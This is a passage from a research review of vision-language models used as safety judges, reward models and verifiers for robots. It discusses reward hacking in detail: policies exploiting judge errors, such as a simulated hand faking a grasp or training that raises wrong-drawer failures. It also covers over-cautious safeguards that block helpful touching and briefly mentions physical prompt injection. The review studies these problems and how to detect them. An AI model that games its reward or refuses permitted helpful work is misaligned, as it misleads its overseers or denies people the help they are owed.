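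*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied similar timing rules to household accidents. They collected 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous, some from a physics simulator and others from Google's video generator Veo 3.1. They drew ideas for the accidents partly from US hospital injury records. The dangers to people include blunt impacts, cuts, burns, electric shocks and chemicals, but some videos show only damage to the home.

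Annotators marked when the robot visibly started towards the danger, when the accident became unavoidable, and when the impact occurred. An alarm earns full marks if it comes after the first moment and at least 200 milliseconds before the second. Even people find it hard to say exactly when a movement becomes dangerous. Annotators disagreed so much about the timing or type of danger in 238 videos that these needed a second round of labelling.

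Pu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5. The models often missed important objects, misjudged when the danger occurred, or failed to work out what would happen next. Every video contains a hazard, so a model that raised an alarm in all of them would have a perfect detection rate. A second measure, the share of alarms raised between the start of the dangerous movement and the impact, penalises alarms that come too early. Neither measure shows how often a model would interrupt a robot that was working safely.

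Pu and colleagues also built HD-Guard, which uses two models. A fast model labels frames green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot, and yellow sends the recent frames to a slower model for closer examination. They report a good balance between speed and accuracy. But while the label is green, the fast model processes only one frame per second and can miss a quick movement. If it labels a danger green, the slower model never examines that danger.

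### Newer models and planned movements

The models in these tests are older than the best ones available in late 2026. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a different form of the problem, where a judge must decide whether a planned movement is dangerous before the robot makes it. The 300 questions come from two simulators and include 101 pairs in which only the planned movement differs, so a judge cannot succeed just by recognising risky objects.

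Most of the hazards involve objects, such as knocking something over or letting it slip. Some involve people, such as when a knife moves towards a hand. Shan and colleagues labelled each movement by running it in the simulator and recording what happened.

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. Safe-Guard, a small network that Shan and colleagues trained for this purpose, scored 94.2%. The comparison favours Safe-Guard, which had learned from about 25,000 labelled examples, many from the same simulators, and received predicted images of the outcome. The general models received the movement as a list of numbers with the units explained, but no picture of the path or definition of a hazard.

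Another comparison suggests that training accounts for much of the gap. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM with 8 billion parameters on their data, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 89.4% on a separate set of 1,352 examples, close to Safe-Guard's 92.1%. VLMs can evidently learn to detect such hazards in familiar simulators, but these figures do not show whether either judge would recognise danger to people in an unfamiliar home.

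### Hazards that disappear before the end

A judge may also fail because it looks at the wrong moment. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. At the end the apple is on a clean plate, so a check of the final state finds nothing wrong, although the apple has touched the dirt. The same check would pass a robot that swung a knife past someone's face and then put it in a drawer.

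IS-Bench ties each safety condition to a particular step. Some conditions must be met before the step, such as removing stains before placing an apple. Others must be met afterwards, such as turning the stove off after using it. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, and about a quarter of the risks call for a precaution before the risky step.

Lu and colleagues used it to test VLMs as planners that choose a robot's next action, so the scores don't measure how well VLMs judge. No planner completed more than 40% of the tasks safely. With only a general reminder about safety, InternVL3-78B met 82% of the conditions that applied after a risky step but only 18% of those that applied before one. A judge that saw only the end of these attempts could miss many of the omitted precautions.

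*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the start, middle and end of an attempt separately, and its automatic evaluators agreed closely with people. In one of its 97 simulated tasks, a robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. The attempt is unsafe if the robot starts moving the can before moving the bottle to safety. Other evaluators check whether the robot hits a protected object on the way, or whether anything slides or falls in the five seconds after the task is complete.

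Human reviewers watched videos of 240 attempts and decided whether the robot had broken the relevant safety rule in each. They agreed with 95.8% of the violations that the evaluators reported, and the evaluators detected 98.8% of the violations that the reviewers saw. The evaluators' F1 was 97.3%, far higher than any VLM scored on TouchSafeBench.

The evaluators read the exact position, orientation and speed of every object from the simulator instead of working from video. They also get a list of which objects are touching and which are supporting others, and they register a contact if the force exceeds 0.1 newtons for several frames. Each evaluator checks for one hazard that its developers have already identified. The high agreement is therefore no evidence that a VLM working from images would do as well.

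The human reviewers did use video, and they reached almost the same verdicts, so a full video and a clear statement of what to look for give a person enough information to judge these hazards. Most of them are falling or colliding objects, which are easier to see than the force on someone's hand. Luo and colleagues also warn that reviewers may overlook brief contacts.

SafeStage also reports that four policies completed 34% of their attempts under ordinary instructions, and that about 71% of those completions broke a safety rule. The researchers designed every task so that the most direct solution was unsafe, so the 71% figure does not estimate how often robots are unsafe in everyday tasks.

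### Recognising danger and acting on it

A VLM that can identify danger when asked may still cause harm when it controls a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested 12 VLMs in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. When asked directly, ten of the VLMs judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. In about half of the attempts that ended in harm, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

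The gap suggests that a separate judge could be useful, because the models showed knowledge when asked directly about risk that they did not apply while working. But the question prompted the models to think about risk, and the scenes were chosen to be hazardous. A judge that often answers "risky" is useful only if it can also approve safe instructions.

Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, found a similar gap in how closely and quickly robots pass different obstacles. A robot should be more careful near a vase than near a rubbish bin, and more careful still near a child. They measured this with an index that is 1 when a robot's caution follows that order perfectly, around 0 when it doesn't depend on the type of obstacle, and −1 when the order is reversed.

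Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.98 when asked only to suggest a distance and speed for each obstacle. When it had to write the robot's whole navigation program, the distances and speeds in the program scored 0.45, and the robot's actual movements scored 0.38. This result is about planning, but it also shows that the lower scores were not caused by an inability to identify which obstacles need care.

### The cost of too much caution

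A judge that raises too many alarms can make a robot useless, and people may learn to ignore the alarms. On TouchSafeBench, GPT-5.5 with all four cameras raised an alarm on 74% of near misses. At that rate, if a robot came close to people 1,000 times and would hit someone in 10 of those cases, the judge would raise about 733 false alarms in the other 990. Even if it also warned of all 10 collisions, only about one alarm in 74 would be real.

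The reasoning behind these alarms often equated closeness with danger, even when the person was standing still or the robot was heading elsewhere. In the real recordings, GPT-5.5 also predicted a near-collision in 8 of the 13 clips in which the robot stayed far away, perhaps because the robot was often out of view. Gemini Robotics-ER raised fewer false alarms but was no better overall at recognising collisions.

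Caution has a different drawback when the task itself requires touching someone. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three VLMs to plan forces for a robot. Some requests were harmful, such as strangling a neck or breaking a wrist, and others were meant to help, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist. The researchers then added a safeguard to the prompt that told the model to stop if its answer might break Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being.

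| Type of plan | Harmful requests answered, without and with the safeguard | Helpful requests answered, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing and twisting forces | 53% → 19% | 50% → 39% |
| Grip forces | 67% → 2% | 91% → 45% |

The safeguard blocked much of the harm, but it also halved the number of helpful grips, including gentle ones such as holding a swollen wrist to check it for fractures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped providing helpful grips altogether, while GPT-4.1 Mini provided all of them. Xie and colleagues counted any plan with enough force as an answer, without checking that it would work or be safe, so some of the lost "helpful" plans might have hurt the patient.

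These 2025 models were planning actions, not judging them, but a judge would face the same conflict if its developers taught it that contact with people is bad. Xie and colleagues note that caring for elderly people at night commonly involves massage and repositioning a wrist or neck. To judge such work, a model would need to know which contact the person wants and whether the force stays within safe limits. TouchSafeBench's labels count every contact between robot and person as a collision, so a judge trained on them would learn to reject even a gentle massage.

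## Experiments that train robots on a judge's score

A policy trained on a judge's score may learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly approves. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing what its developers wanted.

### Early cases

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on scores from a learned reward model. People chose the better of two short clips, and the reward model learned from these choices. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

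OpenAI's announcement of the research described how one policy exploited this reward. A simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people comparing clips were fooled, and the reward model learned the same mistake. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but they did not change the method.

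Other researchers used success classifiers as rewards. The simplest version trains a classifier once, on examples of success and states that a random policy visited. A random policy rarely comes close to finishing a task, so the training data contains few near misses. A policy that trains on the classifier's score can then reach states unlike any in that data and receive a high reward by mistake.

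*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduced VICE, which keeps training the classifier while the policy learns and uses the policy's own recent states as negative examples. If the policy finds a state that earns an undeserved reward, that state soon becomes a negative example, and the classifier learns to reward it less. In simulated tasks such as moving through a maze and pushing a block to a goal, VICE performed about as well as a hand-written reward. Most of the recent judges in the experiments below are large pretrained models that stay fixed during training, so they lack this protection.

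### A rising score with no successes

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of reward hacking with a modern VLM in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They asked the VLM whether a simulated robot had completed an assembly task with a nut, and trained a policy on its answers. Its answer was often "yes" when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose, but the policy never completed the task.

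Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the VLM receives and leaves the VLM unchanged. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task was complete. Each demonstration is cut off at every possible point, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM looks at the first one's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it improves this score:

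score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips approved

Because the second term has a small weight, avoiding false positives matters far more to the score than recognising every success. In a task where a robot puts a can in its place, the judge using the original instruction approved every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it approved no unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007.

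Suppose 5 of a policy's first 100 attempts succeed. At these error rates, a judge given the original instruction would reward all 5 successes and about 25 failures, so only one reward in six would be correct. With the new instruction, it would reward three or four successes and no failures.

Under this weighting, an instruction that made the VLM reject everything would score 1.000, almost as high as the best one, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction, so they repeated the search from different starting points and with different VLMs, and kept the best result.

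On four simulated tabletop tasks, policies trained on true rewards peaked at about 60% to 80% success. Policies trained on most of the learned judges, including RoboReward and RoboCLIP, did not reach meaningful success rates. Rewritten instructions raised success by as much as 40% over the existing VLM judges. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as one trained on true rewards. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The real-robot experiment covered only this task, with three training runs for each reward.

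The unfinished clips all come from good demonstrations, so like other artificial negatives, they lack rough handling and the mistakes that a policy might discover later. Some of the instructions that the search found would be odd as statements of what people want. One was to ignore slight misalignment, and another described a blue stick as red to match how the VLM perceived the scene.

### Success and wrong-drawer failures rising together

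A developer who checked the success rate would quickly notice a policy that never succeeds. But in CriticHack's drawer experiments the success rate improved, so checking it would not have revealed a problem.

Luo and colleagues started with a policy that opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the upper drawer in 14.1%. In each training run, the policy made 5,040 attempts in simulation. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the only reward. For comparison, they trained the same policy in the same way, but based the reward on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested all the policies from the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

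| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Every run with Robometer or RoboReward-8B increased wrong-object failures. The 1.6-point increase under the simulator's measurement was small enough to be chance. The robot, task and training method were the same in each case, so the reward must have caused the difference. The last column also includes successes in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well.

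A second study used a different starting policy and drawer layout. Of the attempts in its five Robometer runs that had previously failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training had mostly taught the policy to open a drawer, and only partly taught it which drawer to open.

Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning gives a policy another incentive to open the wrong drawer. It penalizes the policy at every step, reducing the penalty according to predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It ended wrong-object failures at step 236 of 300 on average, and successes at step 295. A policy could therefore avoid about 60 steps of penalties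 by opening the wrong drawer.

### How a good average hid the error

Before training, Robometer's AUROC on the policy's attempts was 0.850, which would reassure most developers. The policy had failed 424 times, and 72 of those were wrong-object failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the other 352 failures, but only 0.539 against the wrong-object ones. The relation given earlier combines these into the overall value:

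(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Robometer was thus barely better than guessing on the failures that training would make more common. In the second study it was worse than guessing on wrong-object failures. Over all the attempts collected before and during training, its AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against those failures. In 13 of the 16 attempts it scored highest, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

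To test whether Robometer was using the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every kind of outcome. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 for attempts that had opened the top one. Robometer evidently registered that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

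Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the video and instruction in each of these pairs come from different tasks, so they may not teach a judge to tell two similar objects apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### The same policies on a real robot

The errors also appeared on a real Franka Research 3, a robot arm common in research. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated drawers and ran the policies on the arm without further training, 120 times for each reward. A run counted as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 6 centimetres.

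| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference of 14.2 points in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The researchers chose this comparison before the first trial. They did all the training in simulation, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a robot learned from Robometer's scores on real images. However, Robometer's scores on videos of the real robot before training are consistent with the simulated result. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

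### Predicting the errors in advance

According to the rule derived earlier from KL-regularised training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of competing outcomes. A developer can calculate those averages before training, so Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task.

A simulated robot had to put a bright red target cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same red nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes changed which one it stacked, and each decoy stack replaced a correct one. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was in the second position and reduce them if the target was there.

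With the decoy in the second position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to zero. In a third arrangement, the policy trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one, which was easier for Robometer to distinguish from the target. The researchers again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Success rates reached 84% to 88% in the last two arrangements. A developer who tested only one of those two would have seen no sign that the reward depended on position.

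The same comparison can serve as a check before training. A developer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt by its outcome, scores the attempts with the judge and compares the average scores for each outcome. This took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was correct in all nine of the main studies, and in seven of them the researchers had recorded it before training. On a real robot, a person could label 120 to 512 videos by hand.

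The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, it predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. Behaviour that emerged during training, which the rule does not account for, may explain the gap.

Stronger optimisation produced a more familiar kind of reward hacking. In a simpler set-up, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each leading to different movements. In one run with Robometer, success fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts, a drop that a developer would notice, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs in this set-up, but in none of the six drawer runs that used LIV, a judge based on the similarity between an image and a sentence.

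### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images Robometer received. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene at each of the eight frames but returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position. They then rendered the images again and had Robometer score them as usual. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position, and the robot received little credit.

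On the initial policy's attempts, this *re-rendered reward* lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on the re-rendered reward gained 14.1 points in success, while the 1.9-point change in wrong-object failures could have been due to chance. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they disappeared, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary score.

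In a further experiment, rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from restoring the objects. Another experiment gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, and the policy's successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, so the rule removed nearly all the rewards the policy needed to learn from.

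Re-rendering stops a policy from earning credit for the wrong object, but it needs a simulator that can restore the scene, and it hides harm to anything the instruction does not mention. If the robot opened the correct drawer and knocked over a vase, the vase would be upright again in the new images.

Wrong-object failures increased at every stage of Robometer training that the researchers measured, so stopping early would limit these failures but also give up some of the improvement in success. A small classifier trained for this one task, on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, worked much better. Policies trained on its score gained 15.8 points in success with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so Robometer, the general judge, added nothing useful here.

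### When an imperfect judge still helps

Learned judges have nevertheless produced large improvements on real robots. Lee and colleagues trained a WidowX arm on two tasks using scores from RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, or a person's verdicts. *Robometer* compares its own judge with RoboReward-4B on two other tasks. Both experiments used DSRL, a method that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. The table gives success rates over 20 test attempts, and a dash means the researchers did not test that reward.

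| Task | Before training | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | RoboReward | Robometer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 10% | 50% | – | 75% |
| Pull a drawer out | 10% | 45% | 80% | – | 90% |
| Put a bowl on a table | 20% | – | 55% | 85% | – |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | 20% | – | 20% | 70% | – |

With only 20 attempts, 80% and 90% differ by two successes, which could easily be chance. Gumbsch and colleagues also point out that such results often come from a single training run. The larger improvements are harder to dismiss. The bowl policy rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene between attempts.

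*Robometer* attributes part of its advantage to RoboReward's false positives. RoboReward often gave its highest grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Because the grade also determined when an attempt ended, each mistake cut the attempt short and rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the two-stage task, the judge also determined when the robot moved on from the corn to the lid, and training with RoboReward brought no improvement.

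These results are consistent with Robometer's failure on the drawers. A bowl and an unrelated object look different, while two drawers in the same chest may differ only in position. A judge can be good enough for one choice of object and useless for another, so successful training on one task is weak evidence that the judge will work on another.

Lee and colleagues trained policies in three simulated tasks with several versions of a reward model. More accurate versions produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83, and they concluded that accuracy on recordings is a useful guide to the results of training. They measured only success, which helps explain why their result seems to conflict with CriticHack, which shows that a particular kind of failure can become more common even as success rises. In CriticHack's simpler drawer set-up, the change in wrong-object failures had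 a correlation of 0.80 with how far Robometer scored those failures above the average, but only 0.10 with how well it ranked successes above them.

A judge can also improve a policy without new attempts by the robot. In one experiment, Robometer scored a fixed mixture of good and poor recordings of two tasks on a low-cost arm, and a policy trained on the scores succeeded 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative reward. In another, Robometer selected recordings of particular tasks from a large unlabelled collection, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative selection. The other methods also found many relevant recordings, but more of theirs were failed or poor attempts. When a judge filters existing recordings in this way, the policy cannot search for new ways to fool it.

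An imperfect judge is therefore most likely to help when the policy's typical failures look nothing like success (for example, the gripper never reaches the object) and no bad outcome scores much higher than those failures.

### Measuring how easily a policy can exploit a judge

Developers usually report how well their own judge resists reward hacking, and each group tests it differently. In a survey of work up to early July 2026, Wan and colleagues found no shared robotics benchmark for measuring this resistance. They propose that developers score a policy's attempts twice, once with the judge used to train it and once with a panel of judges not used in its training.

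At each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), the developer takes the attempts that the training judge approved, passes them to the panel and reports the share that the panel rejects. If that share grows, the policy is probably learning to satisfy its own judge. The developer also compares how much each score rose between the first and last checkpoints:

confirmed share of the gain = rise in the panel's score / rise in the training judge's score

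If the training judge's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the panel's from 0.30 to 0.40, the confirmed share of the gain is 0.10/0.40, or a quarter. A negative value means that the policy scores lower with the panel than it did before training. The ratio is unstable when the training judge's score has barely risen, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both rises as well.

They also suggest comparing the judge's error rate on attempts from the first and last checkpoints, because an increase would show that training had moved the policy towards behaviour that the judge scores wrongly. Another test is to search for attempts that the judge wrongly approves.

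CriticHack shows that the ratio can look good while one type of failure becomes more common. In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 and the true success rate rose by 0.102. If the simulator's record of success served as the panel, it would confirm about 74% of the gain (0.102/0.137). But wrong-object failures increased by more than three-quarters. A panel therefore has to report the failures that matter separately, because a rising success rate can hide them.

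The choice of judges for a panel also matters. RoboReward-8B gave the initial policy's successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a panel member, it would have approved many of the attempts that Robometer wrongly rewarded. Judges built from similar models and trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so a panel should include another kind of evidence, such as human labels or sensor measurements.

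### From wrong drawers to injured people

None of these experiments measured contact with a person, pain or injury, so the claim that training on a judge's score can make harm to people more common is an inference. It has some support, because the rule that predicted the wrong stacks depends only on scores and on which outcomes compete. The rule would apply equally to a robot that hits someone's hand while delivering a cup, if the judge scored this like any other delivery.

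*Robometer* acknowledges that its judge has no direct access to contact forces and did not learn to predict safety-critical states. It suggests adding a separate output trained on safety labels. In the bowl experiment, the trained policy learned to avoid some of the original policy's collisions with objects and with the gripper. Those collisions could prevent the robot from finishing the task, so a reward for completion discouraged them. The same reward might not discourage the robot from hitting a bystander's hand, because the blow may not interfere with the task.

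Harm could increase even if the judge did not favour it. If one in 20 completed deliveries hits someone, raising a policy's success rate from 20% to 80% increases these hits from 1 to 4 per 100 attempts. Total harm could still fall if failed attempts were more dangerous than completed ones, and failed attempts did have more violations in SafeManip's kitchen and tabletop simulations. Wan and colleagues report that policies that complete more tasks are not safer across the benchmarks that measure safety separately, although SafeManip's tabletop results were an exception.

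A developer could use CriticHack's check to test the inference for a particular robot before training, by labeling which of the initial policy's attempts were harmful and comparing their average score with that of the attempts they compete with. Finding enough harmful attempts would be difficult. If 1% of attempts are harmful, a set of 120 has about a 30% chance of containing none, and a set of 512 would contain about five. The developer would probably have to stage more harmful attempts with a dummy or in simulation, and label them using measured force.

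## Experiments in which a judge revises plans or picks motions

A judge can change what a robot does next without changing the policy's weights. It can criticise an attempt so that a planner writes a better plan, or it can choose among several motions before the robot moves. Choosing beforehand may prevent a mistake that the robot would usually have made by the time it received a critique.

### Revising a plan after a critique

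Plan revision is a loop in which a planner writes a plan, the robot carries it out, a judge reviews the result, and the planner uses the verdict to write a new plan. *Inner Monologue*, a 2022 Google project, gave a language model success-check results, scene descriptions and human comments as text so that it could retry a step or replan. REFLECT (2023), whose recordings FailBench later reused, summarised what a robot had sensed so that a language model could explain a failure and correct the plan.

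Guan and colleagues point out that REFLECT deals with errors that stop a robot from reaching its goal. They built a loop that also looks for faults in completed tasks. Their planner was Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes short programs from a library of commands, in this case for moving and rotating a UR5 robot arm and adjusting its gripper. GPT-4V reviewed a video of each run, and the planner received a description of any fault GPT-4V reported.

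| Task | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over scissors | Sharp end pointed at the person | Corrected after one critique, by turning the gripper 180 degrees |
| Lift an open bag | Gripped the bottom, so the contents spilled | Gripped the opening after about three attempts |
| Pick up bread | Squeezed it out of shape | Minimal force after about five rounds |
| Put down a knife | Tip pressed hard against the cutting board | Placed gently after two rounds |
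| Take a spoon out of a jar | Sauce dripped on the counter | Never corrected |

In the spoon task, the critique correctly noted that sauce had dripped while the robot moved the spoon from the jar to a bowl, but not that this happened because the robot hadn't waited for the sauce to drip back into the jar. The planner then chose a different path but still moved the spoon without waiting any longer. In the researchers' tests on recorded videos, about 69% of the critiques that caught a real fault also identified its cause well enough for a planner to act on it.

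The experiment shows that a planner can use such critiques, but not how often they help. Guan and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with replanning without a critique. The planner made the scissors and bag mistakes only occasionally, so asking it for another program might have corrected them even without a critique. The bread example is better evidence for the critic, since a planner is less likely to choose a minimal force by chance.

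The robot also had to carry out each faulty program before GPT-4V could criticise it. With the scissors, the critique came after the robot had pointed the sharp end at someone. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend using an accurate simulator where one is available. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) found in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* that text placed in a scene can also mislead VLM planners.

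### Refining social gestures in simulation

*The Robot's Inner Critic* (Lim, Yoon and Park, 2026) describes CRISP, a system that creates robot gestures for situations such as a person waving hello. GPT-4o both plans and critiques the gestures, and the whole loop ran in a simulator. The model reads a file that describes the robot's joints, divides the gesture into timed steps and chooses joint angles for each.

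The critic then looks at images of the simulated gesture and checks whether it is appropriate, human-like and complete. If not, the critic identifies the earliest step responsible and proposes a change to a joint. CRISP tries three values for that joint, two in the proposed direction and one in the opposite direction, and the critic scores each result from 1 to 10. A score of 8 or more ends the search. If the best score is 5 to 7, CRISP tries smaller changes, and if it is lower, CRISP tries larger ones. Once the search ends, the critic reviews the whole gesture again.

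Fifty people recruited online rated videos of five simulated robots, each shown in four situations. Each person rated three of the robots on how easy the gestures were to understand, how well they suited the situation and how likeable they were. On a 7-point scale, the average was 4.50 for CRISP, 3.79 for the same system without the critic and replanning, and 3.40 for an adapted version of an earlier method, GenEM. All three differences were statistically significant.

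CRISP did not always score highest. When a small duck-like robot responded to someone with a sad expression, people rated CRISP 3.9 and GenEM 4.4. Lim and colleagues suggest that no single response could satisfy everyone in that situation, because some people want comfort from a robot while others would prefer humour.

CRISP's advantage over the version without replanning could come from the critic's advice or from having more attempts. A smaller test suggests that extra attempts alone are not enough. Ten people judged videos of a humanoid robot waving, and replanning was limited to ten rounds. CRISP needed 3.4 rounds on average and had a success count of 4.6. A version that revised the whole plan at once used all ten rounds in every run and had a success count of 0.9. Lim and colleagues describe these counts as out of five, although the calculation they give would produce a score out of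 ten.

The critic receives still images, which the simulator captures when a pose is complete or a moving joint briefly stops. The critic therefore cannot judge speed or smoothness, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. A fast, jerky wave close to someone's face could look the same as a slow one. Replanning a gesture takes 10 to 20 minutes, so the system suits developers who prepare gestures in advance.

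### Choosing among predicted outcomes

In motion selection, the judge usually chooses among *action chunks*, which are short sequences of commands. *DiVeR* describes a judge that scores each chunk directly from the current camera image and instruction. Another approach is to predict what each chunk would do and judge the predicted result.

Sudhakar and colleagues took the second approach with the critic they had trained on successes and failures. At each decision, the policy proposes 100 chunks of actions, and a program keeps five that differ widely. A video model predicts what the camera would see if the robot executed each one. The critic compares the final predicted frames in all ten pairs, and the robot uses the chunk with the most votes. On the real robot, each chunk contains 32 actions, of which the robot executes 16 before repeating the process.

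With the critic, the robot stacked a cup on a block in 32 of 50 attempts, up from 23 without it. When the robot pushed a bowl onto a mat, the score for how closely the bowl's final position matched the target rose from 0.14 to 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. The gains on the two Lego tasks described earlier were smaller.

Average success across 18 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, with gains on 12 tasks and losses on five. Success rose from 35.6% to 62.3% for closing a toaster oven, but fell from 69.6% to 56.8% for moving an object from the counter to the stove and from 7.2% to 1.3% for closing a blender lid.

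The simulator itself rendered the outcomes in these tasks, so errors by the video model cannot explain the losses. The critic may have preferred worse motions. Keeping the most varied candidates may also have done harm, because it favours unusual motions, some of which are unusual because they are bad. Choosing at random among the same five candidates would help separate these explanations.

On the real robot, the video model adds its own errors. It sometimes showed the gripper holding a Lego brick that the real gripper then missed, so even a perfect critic would have chosen wrongly. Each decision also takes about 26 seconds on eight powerful graphics processors and produces roughly 1.6 seconds of movement at the rate in the training data. Someone could walk up to the robot during those 26 seconds and not appear in any of the predictions.

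Prediction can still be worthwhile. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) compared two judges with the same training labels and candidates. One received the proposed action, and the other received a compressed prediction of the scene after that action. Over 420 simulated tasks, the judge with the prediction tended to do better, most clearly in a set of tasks about handling different objects.

### Three verifiers that score actions directly

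Researchers often call a judge that scores candidate actions a *verifier*. *RoboMonkey* pairs one with OpenVLA. On the real robot, OpenVLA proposes five actions. The system fits a normal distribution to their movements, decides by majority vote whether to open or close the gripper, and draws 16 candidates for the verifier to score. The verifier, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 20 million artificial comparisons between actions. The action closer to the one in a recorded demonstration was labeled as better.

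*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trained a verifier on closeness to a demonstrated action, but this one has only 0.2 billion parameters. It outputs a score and a direction for adjusting the action. The system draws extra candidates in that direction and executes the one with the highest score.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses policies that misunderstand instructions. Before the robot starts, a VLM rewords the instruction in eight ways. At each decision, the policy proposes five action chunks for each wording. A verifier called CoVer scores all 40 against the user's original instruction, selects the wording with the highest average score, and then selects the best chunk for that wording. CoVer learned to match actions with the right image and instruction, using the other actions in each training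 batch as negative examples, so it needed no recordings of failure.

| Verifier | Test | Policy alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | Four unfamiliar tasks on a real robot | 35% | 60% |
| RoboMonkey | Ten long simulated tasks | 49.8% | 56.5% |
| RoVer | Three tasks on a real robot, some with new objects or positions | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| RoVer | Five simulated tasks in a row, with a policy called Dita | 50.0% | 59.2% |
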